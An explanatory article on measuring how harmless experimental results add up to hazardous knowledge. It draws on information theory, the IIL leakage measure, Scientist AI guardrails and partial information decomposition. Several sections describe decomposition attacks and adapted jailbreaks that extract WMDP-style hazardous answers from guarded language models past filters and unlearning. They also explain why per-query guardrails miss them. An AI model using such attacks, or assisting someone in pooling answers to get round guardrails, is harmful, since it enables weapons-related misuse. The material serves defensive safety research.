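# Measuring the hazardous knowledge gained from a series of experimental results

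## How harmless results can add up to dangerous knowledge

Several experiments, each harmless on its own, can together give someone dangerous knowledge. Measuring the accumulated hazard means working out how much closer a person or an AI system has come to a dangerous answer or ability through all the results they have received. Anyone who must approve experiments or answer questions one at a time faces this problem, such as a biosafety committee or the developer of an AI model that answers scientific questions. Much of the mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to describe how much a receiver learns from a message.

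A prize box at a fair shows how knowledge can add up unnoticed. The box has a dial with 16 settings, one of which opens it, and each player gets a single try. Before trying, a player may ask the stallholder to run tests on the lock. Each test shows whether the right setting is in a chosen group of eight. The player is the *requester*, the person, group or AI system that asks for experiments or answers and learns the results. The stallholder is the *screener*, the person or system that decides whether a test may go ahead. The *target* is which setting opens the box; in serious cases, it is a dangerous question or capability. The *history* is every result the player has received so far, including any the stallholder hasn't seen, such as the result of a test another stallholder ran last week. The *baseline* is what the player knows or could do without the results that the stallholder screens,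 for instance from watching earlier players fail.

Suppose the stallholder wants players to win only by luck, and judges each test by itself. Without tests, a player has a 1 in 16 chance. Any one of the following tests, on its own, would leave eight possible settings and a 1 in 8 chance, which he accepts. He therefore approves a test of settings 1 to 8, a test of 1 to 4 and 9 to 12, a test of 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14, and a test of the odd numbers. A player who has all four answers is left with one possible setting, whatever the answers were, and opens the box.

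The stallholder judged every test correctly for a player who knew nothing, but that player existed only before the first test. Four friends could also ask for one test each and compare notes afterwards, and then even a stallholder who remembered each player's questions would see nothing amiss. (Pursuing a forbidden question through permitted questions, and then pooling the answers, goes by the name of a *decomposition attack*.)

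### Information hazards

The standard term for knowledge that can do harm is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can do damage too. It puts no limit on the amount of information, so it covers a set of results as well as a single one.

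Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared developer can fill in alone. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will repeat it. An attention hazard arises when discussion draws attention to something already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the promising ones, and that pointing to a few makes this easier. Experiments also shorten searches. If a screener removes all the data from a report and leaves only the words "it worked", the report may still convey the idea.

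In one of Bostrom's examples, a burglar is better placed if he knows both where a family keeps its money and when the family will be back. With only the first fact he risks meeting the family, and with only the second he has to search the house. But Bostrom set out to catalogue hazards, and he expressly declines to estimate how common or how serious the various harms are. He also gives no unit for adding them up.

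### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory has a unit, though for uncertainty and not for danger. It rests here on reading probability as a degree of belief: 0 for something a person rules out, 1 for something the person is certain of. The player's knowledge of the lock at any moment is then a list of 16 probabilities, one for each setting, that add up to 1. Entropy turns the list into a single number:

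$$H(T) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $T$ is the target and $p_i$ is the probability of its $i$-th candidate. The base-2 logarithm counts how many times a number must be halved to reach 1, so $\log_2 16 = 4$. With $n$ equally likely candidates the formula reduces to $\log_2 n$, so a newcomer to the stall faces 4 bits of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Uncertainty is lower when some candidates are more likely than others. A player who has narrowed the target to two settings and is 90 per cent sure of one has 0.47 bits left, compared with 1 bit at even odds.

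How much can a requester expect to learn from an experiment? The usual answer is the mutual information between the target and the result $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains after the result is known, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The first test of eight settings leaves eight candidates whatever the result, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with the target is 4 − 3 = 1 bit. Each later test in the stallholder's series again halves the number of remaining candidates.

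| Tests done | Settings left | Uncertainty | Chance that the first try is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 bits | 1/16 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

Each test reduces the uncertainty by the same amount, but the first test raises the chance of winning by one sixteenth and the last raises it by one half.

A "no" from a halving test gives as much information as a "yes", since either answer rules out half of the remaining settings. Requesters also learn from failures in less balanced tests. A test that checks only one of the 16 settings has a 1/16 chance of a hit, which would remove all 4 bits of uncertainty. A miss rules out one candidate and lowers the entropy to $\log_2 15$, about 3.91 bits, for a gain of 0.09 bits. The average gain over hit and miss is 0.34 bits, about a third of what the halving test yields. After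 fifteen misses only one setting remains, so a long enough list of failed attempts reveals the answer by elimination.

Averaged over hit and miss, the single check raises the chance of a correct first try from 1/16 to 1/8. The halving test raises it by the same amount but yields three times as much information. The number of bits gained and the chance of success are therefore related, but neither can be calculated from the other alone.

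Mutual information is also an average, computed before the result comes in. It is never negative, but a particular result can leave a requester less certain than before. For example, a player might be 90 per cent sure, wrongly, that the right setting is an odd number, until an imperfect test lowers that belief to 50 per cent. The entropy of the odd-or-even question rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but the player is better off because their belief in the true answer has risen from 10 to 50 per cent. Entropy depends on how widely beliefs are spread, regardless of which candidate is true, so a screener who looked only for falling entropy would miss this player's progress.

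### What the requester knows and what a result contributed

The player who holds three of the four answers has narrowed the lock to two possible settings. The fourth answer adds 1 bit by reducing the two to one, and the player then has all 4 bits there are to know about the lock.

It is harder to say what the player would have lacked without that result, because that depends on facts outside the record of tests. With no other source of information, the player would have lacked 1 bit, and the chance of winning would have stayed at one half. But if a friend had watched the stallholder set the dial and was about to mention that the number is odd, the player would have learned the answer anyway and so would have lacked 0 bits. The figures of 4, 1 and 0 bits are all correct for the same moment.

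People who argue about screening easily confuse these numbers. A stallholder alarmed by the 4 may refuse a test when refusing changes nothing, and one reassured by the 1 may approve the step that completes the answer. Whether a refusal would have helped depends on the last comparison, with and without the result, which requires knowing the baseline. Screeners often don't know it. When the same comparison covers the whole history and is made in terms of the chance of success, the difference is called *uplift*.

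### Why the question arises for AI

AI systems now propose experiments and increasingly run them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review several such systems in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Coscientist used the language model GPT-4 to design, carry out and optimise chemical reactions on automated equipment. BioMARS plans cell-culture work, directs a two-armed robot through it and detects errors in the procedure, with outcomes comparable to manual work. In other set-ups, the results of one round of experiments update the model that designs the next. Chan and colleagues stress that a person still supplies much of what matters, such as expertise and access to materials. Even so, an AI system can request many small experiments and keep every result, which makes it easier for harmless results to add up to dangerous knowledge.

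*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail around another AI system. When the other system proposes an action, the Scientist AI generates plausible readings of the safety rules, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A later summary, *AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, where the predictor first estimates the likely benefits, the harms and the uncertainty.

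The mathematics behind the estimate makes it deliberately pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that holds several theories of the world, each with a probability based on past observations. For a proposed action, the system multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and adopts the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory has probability 0.9 and puts the harm at 1 per cent, while another has probability 0.1 and puts it at 50 per cent. Averaging would give 5.9 per cent. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the system adopts the second theory and reports 50 per cent. The paper proves that, with enough independent observations from one fixed source, the probability of harm under the adopted theory is at least as high as the true probability, provided that the true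 theory is among those considered. Experiments that a requester picks in response to earlier results are not independent, and the paper treats dependent data separately. In both cases the bound applies to a single action in its context.

In the 2025 proposal, a generator suggests experiments, and it is more likely to suggest those that would do more to reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. This reduction, called "information gain", is the mutual information from the lock example, so the generator would favour a halving test (1 bit) over a check of one setting (0.34 bits). Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail should exclude dangerous experiments. Information gain does not distinguish harmless theories from hazardous ones, so the guardrail must do this alone.

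In the 2025 design, the output depends only on the current query. This is a sensible precaution, because a system that carried memory from one query to the next could develop hidden aims. But it also means that a screener can account for earlier experimental results only if someone includes them in the query.

The follow-up paper makes room for that. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, let the guardrail compare two futures, one in which the system releases an answer and one in which it withholds it:

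$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(\text{harm} \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(\text{harm} \mid c, \text{withhold})$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's probability, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and the context $c$ can include past queries but doesn't have to. The system withholds the answer when $\Delta$ reaches a threshold.

In the lock example, giving the guardrail the history improves its verdict on each test but doesn't limit the total increase in risk. Harm here means that the player opens the box, and the player can try right after each answer. With the history, the guardrail scores the first three tests as raising the log-odds of harm by 0.76, 0.85 and 1.10. The fourth makes the player certain of the combination, so its increase is infinite (the paper caps such values). Without the history, the guardrail scores every test as if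 it were the first, at 0.76, and a threshold of 1.2 lets all four through. With the history, the same threshold blocks the fourth test, but the first three answers have already raised the player's chance of opening the box from 1/16 to 1/2, a total log-odds increase of 2.71.

Besides the threshold for each step, Bengio and colleagues define a second threshold for the whole course of deployment, measured against a system that never answers. They use it to define which predictors count as dangerous, but the guardrail does not act on it. Their argument assumes that the step-by-step rule keeps even an ideal predictor under the overall threshold, and they place deliberate human misuse of an honest predictor outside the paper's scope. The proposal therefore offers little assurance against a requester who patiently pools permitted answers.

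*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a working program that checks genome-editing plans after an AI design tool has written them and before a laboratory acts on them. It scores each plan on five kinds of hazard and returns a verdict of allow, flag for review, or refuse. The program first discards the free text around the plan and judges only the plan's structured fields, so rewording the request cannot change the verdict. For the same reason, this part of the program does not take a requester's earlier plans into account. It does combine hazards within a single plan, adding signals of strength $r_i$ as $1 - \prod_i (1 - r_i)$, so that two signals of 0.3 make 0.51 and a further signal can never lower the total.

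A separate monitor searches the log of earlier calls for hazards that a requester has spread over several plans. It caught all 120 split-up plans in its main test. Ali and colleagues constructed those cases to exercise their two combining mechanisms, and they present the result as a check that the mechanisms work, with no claim about other kinds of attack. The monitor also pieces together plans rather than tracking knowledge. The program does not cover what happens in the laboratory after approval, including anything the requester learns from the results.

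## Impermissible information leakage: a measure built for language models

BioFirewall's monitor doesn't try to track what a requester has learned. Doing so requires a number that measures how far the requester's history has moved their beliefs towards a dangerous answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed such a measure for language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* and called it impermissible information leakage (IIL). They posted a first version of the paper in July 2024 and a revised preprint that October, then presented the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

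### Forcing an output and inferring an answer

Most safety tests of language models check whether an attacker can make the model write something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call this attacker a *security adversary*. Their definition assigns every prompt a set of forbidden outputs, and gives the attacker 1 point if the model's reply is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The model is secure if no prompt earns the point. Researchers usually test jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) this way. They check whether the reply opens with certain compliant words, or have a second model rate how harmful it is, then report the share of attempts that succeeded.

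An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question but does not need a forbidden reply to make progress. It gains from any permitted reply that brings it closer to the answer. The player at the fair was an inferential adversary, and the stall would have passed a security test because the stallholder never named the right setting.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman, 2026) gives a harmless demonstration. Holtzman gave five frontier models a secret word and tested whether they could keep it out of their writing. The word never appeared, so a filter searching for it would have passed every text, but a guesser could identify it up to 79 per cent of the time from the topics, imagery and settings the models chose. A stronger instruction to hide the word made some models avoid related material so strongly that guesses fell below chance, and this avoidance was itself detectable.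 Only short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same stock jokes whatever the secret was.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this kind of inference as a game. An adversary asks a limited number of questions of a model that holds a secret, reads the ordinary text it returns, and then judges whether a statement about the secret is true. The adversary's answer is either right or wrong, whereas IIL is graded, so it can measure a requester's partial progress.

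### From accuracy to IIL

Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the screener wants to keep the requester from knowing. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the requester assigns to this answer at the baseline, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability they assign to it after the history.

Glukhov and colleagues reject the obvious measure, accuracy, as too coarse, because it records only whether the requester's favourite answer has changed from wrong to right. Accuracy would show no change if a requester raised the probability they gave the correct answer from 1 to 40 per cent but still gave a wrong one 45 per cent. Yet it would show a complete success if the correct answer rose only from 44 to 46 per cent while the leading wrong answer fell from 46 to 44.

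A finer measure starts from the penalty $-\log p$, which forecasters commonly use to score a prediction that gave probability $p$ to what turned out to be true. Subtracting the later penalty from the earlier one gives

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

This log ratio is also called pointwise mutual information. Glukhov and colleagues don't specify a base for the logarithm. All the worked figures below use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

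The log ratio responds to small changes in confidence, but it takes no account of where the requester ends up. A move from 0.1 to 0.9 and a move from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, and both score 2.20 nats. The first requester now more or less knows the answer, whereas the second still considers it very unlikely. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by the final confidence:

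$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The first move now scores 1.98 nats and the second 0.02.

The multiplication reflects a judgement about danger, and other weightings would also have separated the two cases. This one comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a whole set of beliefs has moved, which adds up the same expression over every possible answer, including the harmless ones. IIL keeps only the dangerous part of that sum. The formula does not require the history to consist of a chatbot's replies, so it applies equally to a series of laboratory results if someone can supply the two probabilities.

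### Averaging over what might come back

A screener has to decide before the answer comes back, and a question may have several dangerous answers. Expected IIL covers both complications. It adds up the leakage over the set $A$ of dangerous answers, and averages the total over the histories $h$ that the requester might receive:

$$\text{Expected IIL} = \sum_h P(h) \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h) \log \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)}$$

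If the inner sum ran over all answers, this would be the mutual information between the answer and the history. Glukhov and colleagues restrict the sum because mutual information would count it as a leak when a requester becomes certain of something harmless, which a screener has no reason to prevent.

Suppose a requester considers four explanations equally likely. One of them is dangerous, and an experiment will show which of the four is true. The mutual information is 1.39 nats (2 bits). Expected IIL is a quarter of that, 0.35 nats, because three of the four results convince the requester of a harmless explanation and contribute nothing.

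The restriction requires someone to draw up the set $A$. This is easy for test questions with an answer key. In real research, the screener may not know which findings would be dangerous until somebody has made them, and a conclusion that is harmless for one question may help answer another. Glukhov and colleagues also use expected IIL to define a limit on what a model may reveal, and any such limit would also require this list.

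### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that experts wrote each question about a precursor, neighbour or component of dangerous knowledge, so that it would be close to that knowledge without containing it. For the conference version, Glukhov and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two safety classifiers flagged as unsafe, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security. The same classifiers later served as filters, so nobody could get an answer by asking one of these questions directly.

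Three small language models each served as a *stand-in requester*, a model tested on the target with and without the history to estimate what a real requester would have learned. The researchers measured each stand-in's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the four options as its next piece of text. Four larger models answered the stand-ins: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, a model with extra training in refusal, and a version of the Llama model that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Three filter models checked the exchanges, and the stand-in got no reply to anything they flagged. Each stand-in had at most six exchanges per question.

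The researchers compared a decomposition attack, in which the stand-in chose the harmless-looking questions itself, with PAIR, an established automated jailbreak that they adapted to the task. They left out questions on which the stand-in already gave one option a probability of more than about 97 per cent.

In the conference version, decomposition produced a higher average IIL than the jailbreak across the guarded models and set off the filters less often. It also turned a larger share of initially wrong answers into right ones. On one question, the stand-in initially gave a wrong option a probability of 84 per cent and the correct one 10 per cent. The correct option's probability rose to 98.5 per cent after the decomposition attack, an IIL of 2.25 nats, and to 80 per cent after the jailbreak, an IIL of 1.66 nats.

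The October 2024 preprint describes a smaller experiment, and its figures don't apply to the later one. For the preprint, Glukhov and colleagues used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, two stand-ins and one guarded model, Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the decomposition attack five times on each question. The table gives the mean IIL with its standard error, and the average number of filter flags per attack.

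| Stand-in and method | Biology | Chemistry | Flags (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreak | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, jailbreak | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

A stand-in that starts at 25 per cent scores 0.95 nats if it ends at 81 per cent and 0.16 if it ends at 38. Decomposition leads in all four comparisons, but for Mistral 7B in chemistry the lead could easily be chance (p = 0.32). The other three p-values lie between 0.0004 and 0.034.

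Li and colleagues recommend unlearning because a model that lacks hazardous knowledge cannot reveal it, even after a jailbreak. In the conference experiment, unlearning cut the Llama model's own score on the WMDP biology questions from 82 to 44 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Decomposition attacks still worked, plausibly because they draw on ordinary knowledge, which unlearning is meant to preserve. But Glukhov and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the procedure for this model, so a better version might have blocked more.

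Harmless pieces of information don't always add up to a dangerous answer, and how often they do depends on the subject. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that results were worse for chemistry than for biology partly because more of the chemistry questions require a single fact that can't be worked out from easier ones. Many of the computer-security questions depended on details that were lost when the stand-in asked about only part of the problem.

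Leakage also tended to be lower on questions where the stand-in started out more uncertain, and Glukhov and colleagues take that uncertainty as a sign of difficulty. The formula may account for some of this. Leakage can reach at most 1.39 nats when the stand-in starts with its belief spread evenly over four options, but up to 2.30 nats when it starts more certain but wrong, with 10 per cent on the correct answer.

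### Two numerical tests

A screener who handles requests one at a time can't get the correct total leakage by adding up the IIL scores for each step. Suppose that a requester's confidence in the dangerous answer rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. The first step scores 0.35 nats and the second 0.53, for a sum of 0.88. Measured as a single step from 0.25 to 0.9, the same progress scores 1.15 nats.

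The missing 0.28 nats (after rounding) comes from the weighting. When the requester's confidence doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, the formula weighted that doubling by 0.5, the confidence after that step. The overall score weights the same doubling by 0.9. The unweighted log ratio adds up exactly. The weighting makes it possible to distinguish a near-certain requester from a doubtful one, but it also keeps the IIL scores for individual steps from adding up to the overall score.

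The gap widens with more steps. In the lock example, the four tests score 0.09, 0.17, 0.35 and 0.69 nats, a total of 1.30, but going from 1/16 to certainty in one step scores 2.77. As the steps get smaller, their sum approaches the difference between the final and initial probabilities. For the move from 0.25 to 0.9, that is 0.65 nats, little more than half the true figure. A running total therefore makes a requester who learns a little at a time look less dangerous than one who learns the same thing in fewer steps.

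In the preprint, Glukhov and colleagues prove that expected IIL does add up, as long as each step takes account of the earlier ones. The two facts are compatible because the proof averages over results that could have gone the other way. A requester at 0.5 who has an even chance of moving to 0.9 or to 0.1 illustrates this. If confidence rises, the steps fall short of the overall score by 0.28 nats. If it falls, the steps come to 0.19 and the overall score is −0.09, so the sum is too high by the same 0.28. Averaged over both cases, the two methods agree at 0.53. But a screener has one actual history to deal with, and the dangerous histories are the ones in which confidence kept rising. Scoring the whole history afresh against the original baseline avoids the error. (A separate theorem bounds the expected leakage of several answers from limits on each, with an extra term for how the answers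 depend on one another.)

The second test concerns requesters who already know a great deal. A move from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the remaining doubt but scores only 0.05 nats, and a move from 0.90 to complete certainty would score only 0.11. A screener that blocked answers leaking more than 0.2 nats would therefore never block a requester who had reached 0.90.

This follows because Glukhov and colleagues set out to measure the extra risk that one guarded model creates. A requester who reached 0.90 by other means gained very little from that model. IIL measures leakage, but the screener in this example needs to measure how close the requester is to the capability. Leaving out the questions on which the stand-in was nearly certain made sense for the experiment, but it also removed the cases in which the two measures differ most.

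### Confidence on a test and usable knowledge

The formula can give a positive score to a stand-in that has become more confident without learning anything. For example, a stand-in might start with 25 per cent on each option, read a useless history, and then assign 100 per cent to an option picked at random. A quarter of the time, that option is correct and the score is 1.39 nats. Otherwise, the probability of the correct option drops to zero, which the formula scores as 0. The average score is 0.35 nats. Three of the eight averages in the preprint's table are lower than that, if they are in nats.

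This doesn't show that the stand-ins were bluffing. The theory behind expected IIL rules the problem out by assuming that the requester updates beliefs correctly, which language models may not do. The plain log ratio would have exposed the bluffer, because it gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers corrected also gives some protection, although a random guesser would correct about a quarter of them. A more direct check would be to show the stand-in an irrelevant history of the same length, because any IIL that remained could not have come from knowledge.

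The probabilities may also not represent what the stand-in would answer. Glukhov and colleagues take them from the model's predictions for its next piece of text. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this scoring method with the answers that models wrote out, and found that it heavily misrepresents those answers in models trained to follow instructions, the type used as stand-ins here. The paper raises particular doubts about sensitive topics, where a model may be about to refuse, and WMDP is full of such topics.

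The four options cause a different problem, since a model can guess the answers to some WMDP questions from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the biology options without the questions, and all three picked the correct one in 405 cases, 32 per cent of the set. Three models guessing independently at random would all be correct in under 2 per cent of cases. The paper keeps the other 868 questions as a more robust subset. In computer security, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 21 questions on which an attempt to restore unlearned knowledge had raised a model's score, and found that the correct answer was the longest option in about half of them. In the 7 remaining questions it was the longest only once. The sample is very small, but it also suggests that the options can give away the answer.

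Such guessing can distort IIL in either direction. If the stand-in spots the correct option at the start, its baseline is too high and it has little left to gain, so IIL understates the leakage. If irrelevant background helps it discard an implausible option, IIL overstates the leakage. Some answers reached this way do draw on real knowledge or reasoning, though. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 180 records of models reasoning from the options alone. Some relied on shallow cues, but others recalled relevant facts or inferred the missing question, as a student with partial knowledge might. *BenchMarker* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats only the shallow cues as a serious flaw.

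A real requester usually has no list of options and has to think of the right answer before becoming confident in it. In Bostrom's terms, a list that contains the correct answer already conveys the idea, so the requester only has to choose it. The stand-ins could also use the options to decide what to ask about, which makes the experiment easier than the situation it represents.

On the other hand, a real requester may be much better at learning from the answers than a small model from 2024. The stand-ins also worked from condensed answers, and Glukhov and colleagues prove in the preprint that condensing a history can never increase the expected leakage, so an expert with the full replies might have learned more. The choice of stand-in made a large difference even among small models. Mistral 7B generally gained the most in the conference version, but Glukhov and colleagues warn against ranking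 the stand-ins by IIL, because the models started from different probabilities. For the same reason, an IIL of 0.5 doesn't always represent the same amount of danger. The figures are most informative when the stand-in and the questions stay the same and only the defence or the method of attack changes.

Even a correct and well-founded answer to a WMDP question does not amount to a capability. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. A requester presumably has the same limitation, and may also lack the practical skill. *FUSE* (2026) raises a related objection to judging the answering model by its knowledge, since a model may know a hazardous fact and refuse to supply it. IIL handles this better because it counts only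 the information that reaches the requester.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) make the strongest criticism of the test questions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of WMDP questions without refusing, so a requester had no need to ask indirectly. Glukhov and colleagues' filters were stricter than these models. Across ten models, Brown and colleagues also found a rank correlation of only 0.11 between WMDP biology scores and general ability in biology. Ten models is a small sample, but Brown and colleagues' replacement questions had a correlation of 0.94 by the same method.

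Brown and colleagues created those questions by having a model rewrite WMDP items to be more harmful and difficult. They kept only the questions that weak models mostly got wrong, well-guarded models refused, and several strong models without such guards answered the same way. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained. The answer key is therefore based on agreement between models, and experts did not confirm it.

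Decomposition still worked on these harder questions and against stronger models than those of 2024. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent of them correctly. When a weak model split up the task and pooled GPT-5's replies, it answered 45 per cent correctly, and 51 per cent after being trained to do this. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 3, 42 and 46 per cent. The direct scores are low because the models refused, so the fairer comparison is with the weak model working alone, which did about as well as random guessing. Brown and colleagues report success rates, which are coarse, as Glukhov and colleagues complained, but a stand-in cannot raise them by bluffing. Their questions are still multiple-choice, so the weak model only had to recognise a dangerous answer, not produce one.

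## How separate findings combine

Decomposition attacks work when pieces of information reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. But pieces can also repeat the same information or contribute independently. A screener who doesn't distinguish these cases will overestimate what some requesters have learned and miss what others have learned.

### Redundant, independent and synergistic results

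Suppose a player at the lock stall already knows from one test that the right setting is between 1 and 8. Repeating that test would give the player no new information, so the two results are *redundant*. Asking whether the setting is odd would give 1 bit, the same as it would have without the first result, so those two results are *independent*.

Two results have *synergy* when together they give information about the target that neither gives alone. For example, two fair coins, A and B, are flipped, and the target is whether they land on different sides. A requester who sees only that A came up heads still thinks the coins are equally likely to match or differ, because B could be either. The same is true of seeing only B. Each flip alone gives 0 bits about the target, while both together determine the answer and so give 1 bit.

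| Pair of results | First alone | Second alone | Sum of separate scores | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same lock test twice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two different halving tests | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two coin flips | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Many pairs of results are mixtures of these cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the ingredients, which researchers call partial information decomposition. For two results $X$ and $Y$ it reads

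$$I(T;X,Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_X + \text{Unq}_Y + \text{Syn}$$

Red, the redundancy, is the information a requester could get from either result. Unq$_X$ and Unq$_Y$ are the unique parts, each available from only that result. Syn, the synergy, is available only from both results together. The information from $X$ alone is Red + Unq$_X$, and from $Y$ alone it is Red + Unq$_Y$.

In one of Williams and Beer's examples, the target has three equally likely answers: 0, 1 and 2. One result shows whether the answer is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. Each result gives 0.92 bits alone, and together they give 1.58 bits, enough to identify the answer. Williams and Beer count 0.58 bits of redundancy, 0.33 bits unique to each result, and 0.33 bits of synergy. The synergy arises because only a requester with both results can confirm that the answer is 0. The separate scores add up to 1.84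 bits, more than the two results give together, so a screener who compared only those two figures would think that the results only overlap.

An older measure, interaction information, is the total minus the separate scores. This equals Syn − Red, a single number. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that researchers who relied on this measure traditionally treated redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive.

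There are standard ways to calculate the total and the information from each result alone. But these three numbers don't determine the four parts, so one part needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each possible answer, they calculate how much each result would reduce a requester's surprise, on average, if that answer were true. They take the smaller of the two figures and average it over all the answers.

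This definition compares amounts of information and ignores content. Two different halving tests of the lock each give 1 bit whichever setting is right, so Williams and Beer's definition assigns them 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Most people would say that each test contributes its own bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the definition does not fully capture redundancy, but it is hard to repair. Rauh (2017) shows in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* that if a measure keeps Williams and Beer's axioms and treats pairs of independent secrets as common sense suggests, it can assign a negative amount of information to one of the parts when there are three results.

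James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *A Perspective on Unique Information*, trace the rival definitions to two contradictory intuitions. The choice of definition is still open. *Partial Information Decomposition of Electronic Observables Along a Reaction Coordinate* (2026), a chemistry paper, uses the 2010 definition and leaves a comparison with its rivals to future work.

A screener can avoid most of this dispute because the total information in a history is the same however anyone divides it. The definitions matter when someone wants to say how much a particular result contributed to the hazard.

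### Secrets divided into shares

Cryptographers create synergy on purpose. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret, such as the combination of a safe, into $n$ shares so that any $k$ of them reveal it and any $k-1$ reveal nothing. He starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's method needs only one numbered share per scientist.

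In the simplest version, any two shares are enough to recover the secret. Suppose the secret is the right setting of the lock, 11. The person dividing it picks a random whole number from 0 to 16, say 4, and uses the line 11 + 4x. The shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, counted on a clock face with 17 hours, so that 17 becomes 0. Share 1 is 15, share 2 is 2 (19 minus 17) and share 3 is 6.

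Someone who holds only share 1 knows that the line passes through 15 at x = 1, but the line could start from any setting. The random number would have been 4 for setting 11, 3 for setting 12, and so on. All these numbers were equally likely, so the holder still considers all 16 settings equally likely. A second share gives the slope. Going from 15 to 2 takes 4 steps on the clock, so the setting is 4 steps back from 15, which is 11.

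For a secret that needs three shares, a parabola with two random numbers replaces the line, and secrets that need more shares use more complicated curves. A player with three shares of a four-share secret would still have 4 bits of uncertainty and a 1 in 16 chance of winning, whereas three of the stallholder's tests left the player with a 1 in 2 chance.

Rauh explains that for any list of combinations of shares, a secret-sharing scheme exists in which each listed combination reveals the secret and any set that contains none of them reveals nothing about it. Refusing to provide a share protects the secret only if every sufficient combination the requester could otherwise obtain includes that share. For example, if any two of three shares are enough, refusing share 1 doesn't protect the secret from a requester who can get shares 2 and 3.

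### Adding up a history

The *chain rule* of information theory gives the correct way to add up results. The total information is the sum of what each result adds, on average, for a requester who already has all the earlier ones:

$$I(T;R_1,\dots,R_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(T;R_i \mid R_1,\dots,R_{i-1})$$

For a repeated lock test, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0 bits. For the coins, the term is 0 bits for whichever flip the requester sees first and 1 bit for the other. The same flip can score 0 or 1 depending on when the requester sees it, so no experiment has a fixed score.

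A screener who scores each coin separately and adds the scores gets 0, and so misses all the information the coins give together. The stallholder's error was milder because he could have avoided it by adding the separate scores for his four tests, which give the correct total of 4 bits.

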